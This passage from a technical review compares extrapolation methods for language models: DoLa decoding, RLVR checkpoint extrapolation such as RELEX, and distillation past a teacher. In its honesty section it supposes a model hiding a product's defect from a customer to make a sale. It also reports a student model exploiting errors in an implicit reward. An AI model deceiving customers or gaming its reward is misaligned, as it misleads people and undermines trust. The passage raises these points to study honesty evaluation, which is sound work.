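|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9% → 79.1% | 42.0% → 66.5% | 67.0% → 67.3% | 75.4% → 73.4% | 77.2% → 78.2% |
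| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.8% → 72.0% | 44.7% → 74.2% | 52.3% → 52.3% | 67.0% → 68.5% | 66.0% → 66.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73.4% → 57.3% | 51.3% → 89.2% | 33.4% → 33.4% | 59.2% → 60.4% | 35.9% → 36.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 78.2% → 78.1% | 76.5% → 91.1% | 65.6% → 65.5% | 73.7% → 71.0% | 51.6% → 50.5% |

With DoLa, the Llama models gave more informative answers on TruthfulQA but fewer true ones. Their accuracy on TriviaQA barely changed, so DoLa didn't give them better access to facts in general.

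Yu and colleagues found a likely reason. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early layer's prediction was almost perfectly even across the whole vocabulary, with an entropy of 11.75 out of a maximum of about 11.76. Subtracting it therefore takes nearly the same number from every token's score, which leaves their order almost unchanged. The large shift on TruthfulQA must then have another cause, plausibly the repetition penalty. If the penalty also covers words in the prompt, it discourages the reply "I have no comment", which the prompt contains. A run with the penalty alone would show whether it causes the shift.

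Their own method builds a better weak model by skipping a few of the full model's middle layers and running the rest. On average, 15.5 of the weak model's 25 most likely tokens were also in the full model's top 25, compared with 0.43 for DoLa's early layer. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score to 81.4%, but its TriviaQA score only to 67.5%.

DoLa's choice of layer also varies little. In Llama 3.1 8B, it almost always picked the lowest layer available. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, saw the same tendency in the original LLaMA 7B, where DoLa picked layer 16 in over 80% of cases. They instead chose layers by attention, the weights that determine how much each layer draws on each earlier token. Picking the layer with the most concentrated attention raised LLaMA 7B's MC2 score from DoLa's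 56.5% to 62.8%, but ranked the best answer first slightly less often. The differences were smaller in the other five main models. On the Wikipedia part of FACTOR, DoLa and all three attention-based rules left LLaMA 65B below its ordinary score of 72.1%. All these tests were multiple-choice, so they don't show whether better layer selection improves written answers.

The results were also mixed for FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models with a different architecture. A separate network, the encoder, processes the prompt, and every layer of the decoder uses its output to generate the answer. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (Sun, Yong and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of instructions the models followed on the benchmark IFEval. DoLa raised the smallest model's score from 20.4% to 22.9% but lowered the largest model's from 28.8% to 25.3%.

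The subtraction can make a model drop an instruction. In one failure that Sun and colleagues report, a prompt asked for a blog post ending with a set phrase. The largest model wrote only the phrase, which passed the test. With DoLa, it wrote a more natural passage but left the phrase out. Sun and colleagues explain that the intermediate layer already favoured the required ending, so the contrast amplified the fluent prose that the later layers had added. This resembles obvious blindness in two-model contrast, where the model loses an easy fact instead of an instruction.

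### Repetition

DoLa sometimes repeats sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so Chuang and colleagues added the repetition penalty. The penalty improved DoLa's results on StrategyQA and GSM8K but worsened those of ordinary decoding. With the penalty, GPT-4 rated the grammar and cohesion of DoLa's chat answers higher than those of ordinary decoding for the three smaller LLaMA models and about the same for the largest.

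DoLa also reduced variety in later models, but by less. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) measured what share of the two- to four-word sequences in stories were not repeats. DoLa lowered this share by about 8% for a Llama model with one billion parameters and by 2% to 3% for two larger models. The stories remained about as coherent and followed the instructions about as well.

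### Extrapolating past the last layer

DoLa treats the last layer as the most reliable. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that some predictions would keep improving if the network had more layers. It estimates what the extra layers would predict by extending the trend of the model's last ten layers.

The method first checks whether the size of the change from one layer to the next has itself shifted sharply at the end of the network. If so, it takes the most likely tokens, keeps those whose probability rose or fell steadily, and fits a straight line to each. In a 60-layer model, it fits the lines to layers 51 to 60 and reads them off at an imaginary layer 65. With invented numbers:

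| Token | Layer 51 | Layer 60 (last) | Layer 65 (imaginary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 38% | 48% |
| B | 50% | 41% | 36% |

Extrapolation reverses the last layer's ranking of B above A. Extending a line that spans nine steps by five layers corresponds to α = 5/9, or about 0.56, measured in probabilities. The method then subtracts an early layer's log-probabilities, as DoLa does, but selects that layer by its entropy.

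On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, LLaMA 7B ranked the best answer first on 25.6% of questions. Extrapolation alone raised this to 26.8%, the contrast alone to 32.7%, and both together to 36.1%. Extrapolating every token, including those without a steady trend, lowered the combined result to 30.5%. Steps of about five layers worked best on average, and scores dropped rapidly beyond that as unwanted tokens rose to the top. On open-ended questions, the full method's share of answers that were both true and informative was only 1 to 2.5 points higher than DoLa's.

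The combined method also depends on the rule used to choose the early layer. Das and colleagues use one rule for TruthfulQA and the opposite rule for their other benchmarks. With the wrong rule, the 36.1% falls to 30.2%. A deployed system would have to select the appropriate rule for each question.

### Is greater truthfulness better alignment?

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of decoding methods that covers both DoLa and the extrapolation past the last layer, lists reducing hallucinations as a way to improve alignment. This is right in the broad sense of alignment, because people who ask a question usually want a true answer. But a model can give more true answers without becoming more honest, because honesty is a disposition to say what one has reason to believe, even when a falsehood would be more rewarding.

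DoLa probably changes how well a model retrieves facts rather than this disposition. It leaves the weights alone and performs the same subtraction whether or not the model has anything to gain by misleading someone. Chuang and colleagues attribute the gains to knowledge the model already has, and they acknowledge that DoLa can't correct misinformation learned in training.

TruthfulQA can show whether a model repeats misconceptions less often, but not whether it gave an earlier false answer because it didn't know the truth, because the myth was more familiar text, or because it was willing to deceive.

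The scoring is also a problem because it rewards caution and phrasing as well as knowledge. When Chuang and colleagues contrasted LLaMA 33B with the 7B model, 81.5% of the answers counted as true, but the model declined to comment on 62.7% of the questions. Yu and colleagues' method often produced "I have no comment" followed by a short reason, which the judges accepted as both true and informative. These answers helped the method reach the highest combined score in their comparison.

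A test of honesty would need questions that the model can answer correctly but has a reason to answer falsely. For example, researchers could confirm that a model can identify a product's defect, then ask it to sell the product and check whether it admits the defect to a customer. DoLa might even make the model less honest in this test. If the early layers already favour mentioning the defect and the later layers turn the answer into a sales pitch, subtracting the early layers' predictions would strengthen the pitch.

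## Skipping ahead in reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass tests. The program replaces the reward model used in RLHF, and developers use RLVR mainly to improve reasoning. RLVR takes a lot of compute because the model has to write many long solutions at every training step. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, estimate that a typical run takes about 2,000 GPU-hours. If the weights keep moving in the same direction, a developer could stop training early and extrapolate the remaining change in the weights. The weaker and stronger models are then an earlier and a later checkpoint from the same run.

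In GRPO, a popular RLVR algorithm, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two solutions out of eight are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a solution gets that solution's score, so the training signal is very noisy, and even a bad step is rewarded if the final answer is right.

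### How straight the path is

Wang and colleagues took checkpoints from twelve RLVR runs, covering three training algorithms and seven models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line explains. The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87 in every run. A weight that wandered at random would have an R² of about 0.44 on average, so most of these weights had a real trend. For comparison, an SFT run had a median of 0.43, though its learning rate was a thousand times higher than in most of the RLVR runs.

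The outputs changed just as steadily. Wang and colleagues had the base model write solutions to competition problems, then tracked the probability each later checkpoint assigned to every token in them. The median R² for the log-probabilities was between 0.73 and 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more probable, while the probabilities of tokens in calculations barely changed.

Wang and colleagues attribute the straight path to the noisy signal. Over many steps, they argue, random errors in the reward cancel out and leave the patterns that most successful solutions share, which keep moving the weights in the same direction. The trend remained when they changed the optimizer, raised the learning rate tenfold or started from a model without SFT. Adding noise to SFT by flipping the sign of the loss on random tokens also made its path straighter, raising the median R² from 0.43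 to 0.58, although too much noise lowered it again.

But a line that fits a finished path may still be a poor forecast. In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) fitted lines to the first ten checkpoints of a run and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, R² was below zero, so the average of the five later values would have been a better guess. This test is harsh, because a trend doesn't stand out much from noise over only five checkpoints, but it is closer to what extrapolation requires than fitting a finished path.

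### Predicting a later checkpoint from two earlier ones

Write W(t) for the weights at step t. From checkpoints at steps t₀ and t₁, Wang and colleagues predict the weights at a later step t′ as

W(t₁) + α × (W(t₁) − W(t₀)), where α = (t′ − t₁)/(t₁ − t₀)

Extrapolating from the checkpoints at steps 100 and 200 predicts step 300 with α = 1 and step 400 with α = 2. If a weight is 0.5000 at step 100 and 0.5003 at step 200, its predicted value at step 300 is 0.5006.

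The test used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and AIME24, a set of problems from a school mathematics competition, with accuracy averaged over 64 attempts. Accuracy rose with extrapolation distance and then fell. With checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, it peaked near an extrapolated step 900, or α = 2.

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to errors in the estimated slope. If 0.0001 of the weight's increase in the example was noise, the prediction is too high by 0.0002 at step 300 and 0.0003 at step 400. The true change in the weight grows in the same proportion, so the growing error alone doesn't explain why accuracy falls. The harm from a weight error probably grows faster than the error, while the benefit of further training levels off.

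They recommend taking the first checkpoint after 20% to 30% of the available training steps, once the unstable early phase is over, and the second as late as possible. As in contrastive decoding, the best α depends on the task.

Extrapolating the logits of two checkpoints gave higher accuracy than ordinary training, with 44.6% against 41.9% on AIME24, 33.3% against 31.4% on AIME25 and 89.0% against 88.0% on MATH500. Wang and colleagues suggest that extrapolation continues the early improvement without the damage that late training can do. The coding gain, from 17.9% to 19.8% on LiveCodeBench, is less convincing because elsewhere in the same paper ordinary training reaches 28.6% on that benchmark after 1,200 steps.

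Wang and colleagues also alternated real training with extrapolation to keep errors in the weights from building up. When they followed every 20 real steps with 100 predicted ones, the model passed 38% on AIME24 after 180 real steps. Ordinary training needed 1,100 steps, so alternating was 6.1 times faster. A schedule of 100 real and 100 predicted steps was only 1.6 times faster at reaching 40%.

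Raising the learning rate doesn't give the same benefit. A tenfold increase lowered AIME24 accuracy from 42% to 32%. A single update has a correlation below 0.03 with the overall direction of training, so larger steps mostly amplify noise. Much of that noise averages out in the difference between two distant checkpoints.

### Reducing the path to one direction

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, use every early checkpoint instead of two. Their method, RELEX, makes a rank-1 approximation of the path, which describes it as one fixed pattern of change multiplied by a number that varies over time. Here is an invented example with two weights, where the changes from the base model are in millionths:

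| Step | Change in weight 1 | Change in weight 2 | Rank-1 approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1 × (1, 2) |
| 50 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2 × (1, 2) |
| 75 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3 × (1, 2) |

The multiplier grows by 1 every 25 steps, so it should reach 20 at step 500, which gives predicted changes of 20 and 40. RELEX uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the best pattern for each block of weights separately. It then fits a line to each multiplier and adds the predicted changes to the base model. This takes very little compute compared with training.

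Wei and colleagues trained three models on the MATH dataset for 500 steps, by which point accuracy had levelled off. They predicted the result from the first 75 steps for the two smaller models and from the first 20% of training for the largest. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH, followed by the average over MATH and five sets of competition problems.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
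|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.2% / 19.1% | 64.0% / 26.2% | 73.9% / 30.8% |
| Full training | 71.5% / 28.4% | 85.5% / 42.3% | 88.5% / 47.1% |
| Logits from two checkpoints | 64.9% / 25.0% | 79.2% / 36.7% | 81.8% / 40.7% |
| Weights from two checkpoints | 70.4% / 28.3% | 82.8% / 40.3% | 87.2% / 43.7% |
| RELEX | 71.6% / 30.0% | 85.6% / 43.0% | 87.4% / 46.2% |

RELEX roughly matched full training with 15% to 20% of the compute. Extrapolating logits did worst, although it had beaten ordinary training in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps logit extrapolation needs later checkpoints than those from the first fifth of a run.

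Much of the improvement came from the real training. For the 1.5B model, RELEX's prediction for step 100, only 25 steps past the last real checkpoint, scored 67.8%. Extrapolating from there to step 500 added 3.8 points, compared with 6.0 for the 4B model. The headline results are also slightly inflated, because Wei and colleagues tried four observation windows and the ones they feature gave the best MATH scores at step 500. The other windows scored up to three points lower.

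RELEX's advantage may come from removing noise. Extrapolating the 1.5B model's raw weights from 75 observed steps to step 500 gave 70.7% accuracy. Keeping five or ten directions gave about the same accuracy, while keeping only one gave 71.6%. Replacing the straight line with a cubic curve reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

Wei and colleagues also point out that the multiplier follows a line with an R² above 0.98 for most blocks, and that in a typical block the main direction accounts for 81.4% of the variation in the top five directions. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the corresponding figures for a pure random walk away from the starting weights are about 0.96 and 84%. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) found that the paths of image classifiers in training, reduced to their main directions, closely resemble random walks.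 The accuracy is better evidence that the direction matters, since a random change in the weights wouldn't take a model from 48% to 71% on MATH.

Much longer extrapolations are unreliable, as these MATH scores show:

| Model | Steps observed | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 50 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 125 | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
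| Qwen3 4B | 50 | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

The paper's abstract describes continued improvement when RELEX extrapolates from the first 50 steps to step 1,000, but all three models scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500. The 8B model ended far below its untrained score of 73.9%. Observing more steps helped the 1.5B and 8B models but hurt the 4B model, so a developer can't assume that a longer observation window is safer.

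Chen and colleagues instead train a small neural network to predict the path. They train the language model for 150 steps, extrapolate, and then train it for another 100. A 7B model trained this way averaged 24.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.0% after 400 ordinary steps, while using 37.5% fewer steps. In their tests, two older straight-line methods did no better on this model than 250 steps of ordinary training. They did not test RELEX, which came later. Wei and colleagues found that replacing their straight line with a neural network made little difference.

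### Similar scores from different weights

To check RELEX's predictions for the 1.5B model, Wei and colleagues compared the predicted change from the base model with the change in the real run. They used cosine similarity to compare the directions of the two changes and a ratio to compare their sizes.

| Step | Similarity of direction | Predicted size ÷ true size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 | 1.26 |
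| 500 | 0.35 | 2.70 |

By step 500, the predicted change in the weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with the true change and was 2.70 times as large. These two errors partly offset each other, because the part of the predicted change that lies along the true direction is 0.35 × 2.70, or about 95% of the true change. The rest is at right angles to the true change and about 2.5 times its size. These estimates are rough, because 0.35 and 2.70 each summarise many blocks of weights. If they are about right, the predicted model is further from the real step-500 model than the untrained model is, yet it scores 71.6% on MATH, compared with 71.5% for the real one.

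The sideways part may do little harm because most changes to a network's weights barely affect its output. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared training updates with random weight changes of the same size. In released models with seven or eight billion parameters, RLVR updates changed the output 388 to 1,508 times as much as the random changes did, measured by KL divergence. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change's size, so a random change 2.5 times as large as the update would have about six times the effect of one the same size as the update, which is still far less than the effect of the update itself.

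However, RELEX's sideways part comes from the direction of the first 75 steps rather than a random one, so it may contain early habits that greatly affect the output without changing the final answers to mathematics problems.

Accuracy also seems fairly insensitive to the exact size of an update. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the largest component of each weight matrix's update and varied its strength. Accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, peaking at about 0.7 times the size of the full update. The collapses at step 1,000 show that this tolerance has limits.

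Another reason is that late training adds little accuracy. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained a 7B model on MATH for 20 passes through the data, and its accuracy on new problems levelled off early. The share of training weight on problems it already solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Late training can therefore keep changing the model's parameters without raising its accuracy much, and a predicted model can match that accuracy without reproducing those changes. Stopping training sooner may also achieve some of RELEX's saving.

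Nobody has measured how much each of these reasons contributes. One direct test would be to add only the sideways part to the real step-500 model and see whether its answers change.

### What training for correct answers changes

One checkpoint in each pair has had more training for correct answers than the other, so a higher mathematics score after extrapolation is evidence that a gain in capability can be extended. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested honesty, refusals or other value-laden behaviour, so we can't tell from their results whether the extrapolated models have better or worse values.

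Even the gain in capability may be narrower than it seems. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1B model through 13 RLVR checkpoints. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. But with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, it already solved 94.5% of them at least once at the first checkpoint they tested, and 96.9% at the last. They also planted arithmetic errors in its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's activations. The classifiers worked about equally well at every checkpoint.

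Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR made the model more likely to give its best solution first, without improving how it represents mistakes. The study covers one small model and a gain of only 3.3 points, and its first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so larger changes may have happened earlier. Wang and colleagues think the straight path of training also supports this view, because later training mostly strengthens what early training began. That argument is weaker, because a model could also learn a new skill by moving steadily in one direction.

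The closest evidence on safety comes from Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. They kept only the largest component of each matrix's update and enlarged it to the size of the full update. In four models trained with RLVR alone, this lowered scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, by 3.8 to 4.5 points. A fifth model, whose training also included SFT, gained 21 points.

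Ye and colleagues conclude that the smaller components preserve abilities outside mathematics, including safety. But scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell by about three points in the same four models, so the drop in safety may come from general damage rather than a change in values. Enlarging the main component is also a form of extrapolation, and the experiment can't separate the harm of overshooting from the harm of omitting the other components. RELEX also discards most of the update and enlarges what remains, although it selects its directions differently. Anyone who uses a RELEX model as an assistant should therefore retest its safety, even if its mathematics score matches that of the fully trained model.

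## Training a student to go past its teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. If the target probabilities are extrapolated past the teacher's, the student learns the extrapolation and can then run without the other models. Unlike ExPO, this method doesn't assume that quality keeps rising along a straight line through the weights, because training can move the weights in any direction to match the target.

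### Correcting a student token by token

In the simplest kind of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to imitate them by SFT. The student then sees only text that the teacher would write. When it later makes a mistake of its own, it has to continue from a passage unlike anything in its training. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers. Both models then compute a probability for each token the student wrote, given the text before it, and the token's score is

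log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, which reduces the KL divergence between student and teacher on the student's own text. Each token gets its own score, whereas RLVR gives one reward for a whole solution.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, showed that this is a form of reinforcement learning. They introduced a third model, the reference, and added and subtracted its log-probability:

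log(teacher/student) = log(teacher/reference) − log(student/reference)

The first term on the right is an implicit reward. Averaged over the student's answers, the second is the KL divergence from the reference. Ordinary on-policy distillation therefore maximizes the implicit reward under a KL penalty, with equal weight on both. Yang and colleagues multiplied the reward by λ, and the ideal student then satisfies, apart from a constant for each prompt,

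log(student) = log(teacher) + (λ − 1) × log(teacher/reference)

This is the general extrapolation formula with α = λ − 1. DeRa approximates the same reweighting while generating text. Yang and colleagues call the method ExOPD when λ is above 1.

Suppose the reference gives a token 10%, while the teacher and the student both give it 40%. Ordinary distillation wouldn't change the student's probability, because it already matches the teacher's. At λ = 1.25, the token still has a score of 0.25 × log 4, or about 0.35, so training keeps raising its probability toward a target of 40% × 4^0.25, or about 57% before rescaling. Like DeRa, the method uses only each token's immediate score and doesn't account for how the token affects the rest of the answer.

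### Results with Qwen3-4B

Yang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode. To make the teachers, they trained one copy on mathematics for 500 steps of GRPO and another on code for 300 steps. The original model was both the student and the reference. Distillation took 50 steps. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems and three sets of coding problems.

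| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Teacher after 100 more steps | 46.9% | – |
| ExPO (weight extrapolation) | 45.8% | 61.0% |
| Ordinary distillation (λ = 1) | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| ExOPD (λ = 1.25) | 48.0% | 62.1% |

ExOPD beat the mathematics teacher by 2.0 points and the code teacher by 0.9. Training the mathematics teacher for another 100 steps improved its score by only 0.9 points, so stopping its training early doesn't explain all of ExOPD's lead. ExPO ended 0.2 points below the teacher in both subjects.

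When λ was between 0 and 1, the student's accuracy and answer length were between those of the original model and the teacher. Answers kept getting longer above λ = 1, and at λ = 1.5 accuracy fell and training could become unstable. Yang and colleagues suspect that the student was exploiting errors in the implicit reward by favoring a few tokens whose log-ratios were far too large.

These gains are small given the size of the tests. The four competitions have 120 problems in total, so two points equals 2.4 problems, although making 32 attempts at each problem reduces the noise. Yang and colleagues also chose λ = 1.25 after seeing the results on these benchmarks. They kept that value when they distilled both teachers into one student, which scored 47.7% on mathematics and 62.0% on code, again above both teachers. ExPO scored higher on code (62.6%) but was a point below the mathematics teacher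 on mathematics.

With teachers trained for 1,200 steps, ExOPD's advantage over the mathematics teacher shrank to 0.3 points, while its advantage over the code teacher was 1.2 points. Longer training may leave less improvement in mathematics for extrapolation to add. It may also add more habits that aren't worth amplifying to the difference between the two models, as seems to have happened when Zheng and colleagues extrapolated models after longer preference training.

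A second team repeated the experiment with the same base model and similar teachers. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, confirmed the mathematics result, with ExOPD scoring 47.5% at λ = 1.25, compared with 46.3% for ordinary distillation and 46.0% for the teacher. On code, however, ExOPD scored 61.7%, below both ordinary distillation (62.6%) and the teacher (63.5%). The best λ depends on the subject. For code it was 1.5, where ExOPD scored 63.6%, only 0.1 points above the teacher.

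### Which earlier model to subtract

The reference has no effect at λ = 1, because it cancels out of the equation. Above 1, it determines the direction of extrapolation. When the teacher is a further-trained copy of the student, the student's starting checkpoint is the natural choice. When the teacher is a larger model, a developer can subtract either the student's starting model or the teacher's own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. The two options are related by

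log(teacher/student's start) = log(teacher/teacher's start) + log(teacher's start/student's start)

The first term on the right measures how reinforcement learning changed the teacher, so it's a true implicit reward. The second is the difference between two models of different sizes before that training. If the teacher gave a token 50% probability both before and after reinforcement learning, the first term is zero. But if the student's starting model gives the token 10%, using that model as the reference adds a reward of log 5, or about 1.6. That reward may only reflect the larger model's phrasing or knowledge the student lacks.

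Even this noisier reference can help. Yang and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to teach two smaller ones, and the reference they subtracted was each student's starting model. Compared with ordinary distillation, ExOPD raised the average math score from 23.1% to 25.4% for a 1.7B student and from 42.6% to 45.3% for a 4B student. Both students stayed far below the teacher, which scored 59.7%.

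Yang and colleagues couldn't get the 30B model's earlier checkpoint, so they tested the cleaner reference with their own 4B teachers and a 1.7B student. Using the teacher's earlier checkpoint as the reference improved ExOPD in both mathematics and code. However, developers rarely release such checkpoints, and a larger reference takes more compute to run.

Much of the difference between a teacher and its student can be style. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, compared a 4B teacher with a 1.7B student on 8,192 solutions to mathematics problems. They sorted tokens into groups, including style (such as linking phrases and formatting) and mathematics (such as numbers and operators). The average gap between the two models' log-probabilities was 1.23 for style tokens and 0.35 for mathematical ones. Amplifying that gap would therefore affect style tokens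 most.

Comparing a model with its own earlier checkpoint doesn't remove this problem. When Fang, Zhong and colleagues compared the student with its pretrained version, the gap was 4.1 times as large for style tokens as for mathematical ones. That comparison covers all of the student's training after pretraining, including SFT, so the imbalance may be smaller for reinforcement learning alone.

They also tried to train the student without a teacher, by amplifying its difference from its pretrained version. They remeasured the difference after every round, so each move away from the pretrained model changed the next round's training signal and reinforced the drift. The student's accuracy fell to zero on all six benchmarks, and all 10,560 of its answers were 5 to 13 tokens long. When they kept only the changes whose direction matched the teacher's signal, the student averaged 52.6%, compared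 with 42.9% for ordinary distillation and 47.1% for ExOPD.

ExOPD itself beat ordinary distillation in four of the five teacher-student pairs, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. In the fifth, which had a MiMo teacher and a Qwen3 student, it lowered the average from 50.7% to 44.4%. That teacher came from a different developer, so more of the difference between the two models may have been unrelated to skill. ExOPD's student did not overtake its teacher in any of the five pairs.

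*DreOPD* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same extrapolation to image generators and deliberately degrades the reference, either by adding mild noise to its output or by storing its weights less precisely. This widens the difference, so the same λ produces a longer step. The paper proves that the expected reward rises with λ, assuming that the teacher is exactly optimal for that reward and that the degraded model differs from it only in how strongly it follows the reward. Noise is unlikely to change only that, which is why the amount of degradation needs tuning.

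### Adjusting the strength by reliability

ExOPD applies the same λ to every token, however doubtful the log-ratio. Sun and colleagues instead leave the ordinary correction towards the teacher unchanged and adjust only the extra push. In their method, REOPD, a token's score is

log(teacher/student) + γ × q × log(teacher/reference)

ExOPD at λ = 1.25 corresponds to γ × q = 0.25 for every token. In REOPD, q depends on how closely the student and teacher agree about the token. With x = log(teacher/student),

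q = exp(−(e^x − x − 1)/0.007)

The value of q is 1 when the teacher and student agree exactly, and it falls quickly as they diverge. If the teacher gives a token 50%, q is about 0.53 when the student gives it 55%, and only 0.11 when the student gives it 60%. The student therefore catches up with the teacher on a token before the method pushes it much further.

The other factor, γ, is the same for every answer in a batch. It increases when q leaves most of the extra signal in place and decreases when the remaining log-ratios are large. It is at most 1, so the effective λ is at most 2. By the end of training, the average effective λ was between 1.81 and 1.85. Even a fixed λ of 1.5 had lowered mathematics scores, so filtering out the doubtful tokens seems to make a much larger λ safe for the others.

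The scores improved only slightly, however. REOPD reached 47.7% in mathematics, compared with 47.5% for ExOPD at λ = 1.25, a difference of about seven correct answers out of 3,840. In code it scored 63.5%, better than ExOPD at λ = 1.25 but about the same as the teacher. Across four settings, REOPD scored between 0.15 points lower and 0.42 points higher than the best fixed λ for each setting. Its main benefit is that a developer doesn't have to search for λ again in each new setting.

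Almost all of this comes from q. Removing it lowered the mathematics score to 43.4%, while replacing the changing γ with a fixed 0.25 made no difference. But agreement between two models is only a rough sign of reliability. Sun and colleagues point out that q can't detect when the student and teacher are both wrong, and REOPD then amplifies the error at nearly full strength.

### Capping the distance from the teacher

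*D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) separates the direction of extrapolation from its distance. With a fixed λ, the target moves far from the teacher wherever the log-ratios are large, even where they are unreliable. D²-OPD limits the KL divergence between the target and the teacher to ε at every token. If the proposed target exceeds this limit, the method shortens the step until it fits.

The direction combines the difference between the teacher and its own earlier checkpoint with the difference between the teacher and the student's starting model. At each token, the smaller difference gets more weight. The method uses only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, which works like the plausibility mask in contrastive decoding. It trains with a version of the KL divergence that still gives the student a training signal on good tokens it would almost never generate.

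The limit restricts how much probability the target can give to tokens the teacher finds improbable. Take a group of tokens with a combined probability of ρ under the teacher. Raising the group's share to w costs a KL divergence of at least w × log(1/ρ) − log 2. This cost can't exceed ε, so

w ≤ (ε + log 2)/log(1/ρ)

With ε = 1, tokens that the teacher gives a total probability of 1% can get at most 37% of the target's probability. The limit is 25% for a total of one in a thousand and 12% for one in a million. This guarantee is fairly weak for any single token, because the limit falls only with the logarithm of ρ. Extrapolation with a fixed strength has no such limit. Fang, Wang and Pei prove that errors in the log-ratio can then give a very rare group of tokens a large share of the target, even if the errors are tiny on average. Errors on rare tokens barely affect the average because it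 weights each token by the teacher's probability.

Yang and colleagues suggest that ExOPD's answers may be longer because the implicit reward is biased towards length. Based on this result, Fang, Wang and Pei suggest instead that the log-ratio may be too high for some rare tokens that restart or repeat the reasoning. At λ = 1.25, a ratio that is 16 times too high doubles a token's odds, because 16^0.25 = 2. Raising the chance of "wait" from 1% to 2% has little effect at any one point in a solution, but over thousands of tokens it could make the model start again twice as often.

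The measurements don't show which explanation is right. Models trained with ExOPD generally wrote much longer answers than those trained with D²-OPD, as the rival explanation predicts. But answers also stayed short with Direct-OPD, another method that amplifies a log-ratio, even though it has no cap at each token. D²-OPD differs from ExOPD in its direction and training loss as well as its cap, so running ExOPD with only the cap added would be a better test.

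Fang, Wang and Pei compared the methods on three sets of competition mathematics problems, using three pairs of Qwen3 models. Each column heading gives the sizes of the teacher and the student.

| Method | 8B to 4B | 4B to 1.7B | 30B to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 19.6% | 4.8% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary distillation | 27.6% | 14.2% | 38.9% |
| ExOPD | 32.1% | 20.0% | 33.8% |
| Best other method | 37.7% | 20.8% | 44.5% |
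| D²-OPD | 47.2% | 22.3% | 46.3% |
| Teacher | 77.8% | 34.7% | 78.4% |

D²-OPD beat the strongest competitor by 9.45 points in the first pair and by less than two points in the others. All of its students still scored far below their teachers, even though the training target lay beyond the teacher. In these experiments, extrapolation helped teach a weaker model faster but didn't produce a model better than those that already existed.

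Extrapolation accounts for most of the gain. Without it, the 4B student scored 34.2% instead of 47.2%, while removing only the cap lowered the score to 43.3%. In the same setting, ExOPD's score fell from 32.1% at λ = 1.25 to 23.3% at λ = 2, below the 26.1% it reached with no extrapolation.

The case for a tight cap is weaker in the pair with the 30B teacher, where the student's score rose from 43.2% at ε = 1 to 48.5% at ε = 16, the loosest cap tried. That cap hardly restricts anything, because it lets the target put all its probability on a token that has one chance in nine million under the teacher. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Fang, Wang and Pei acknowledge that their method doesn't determine the best distance.

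### Carrying a difference to another model

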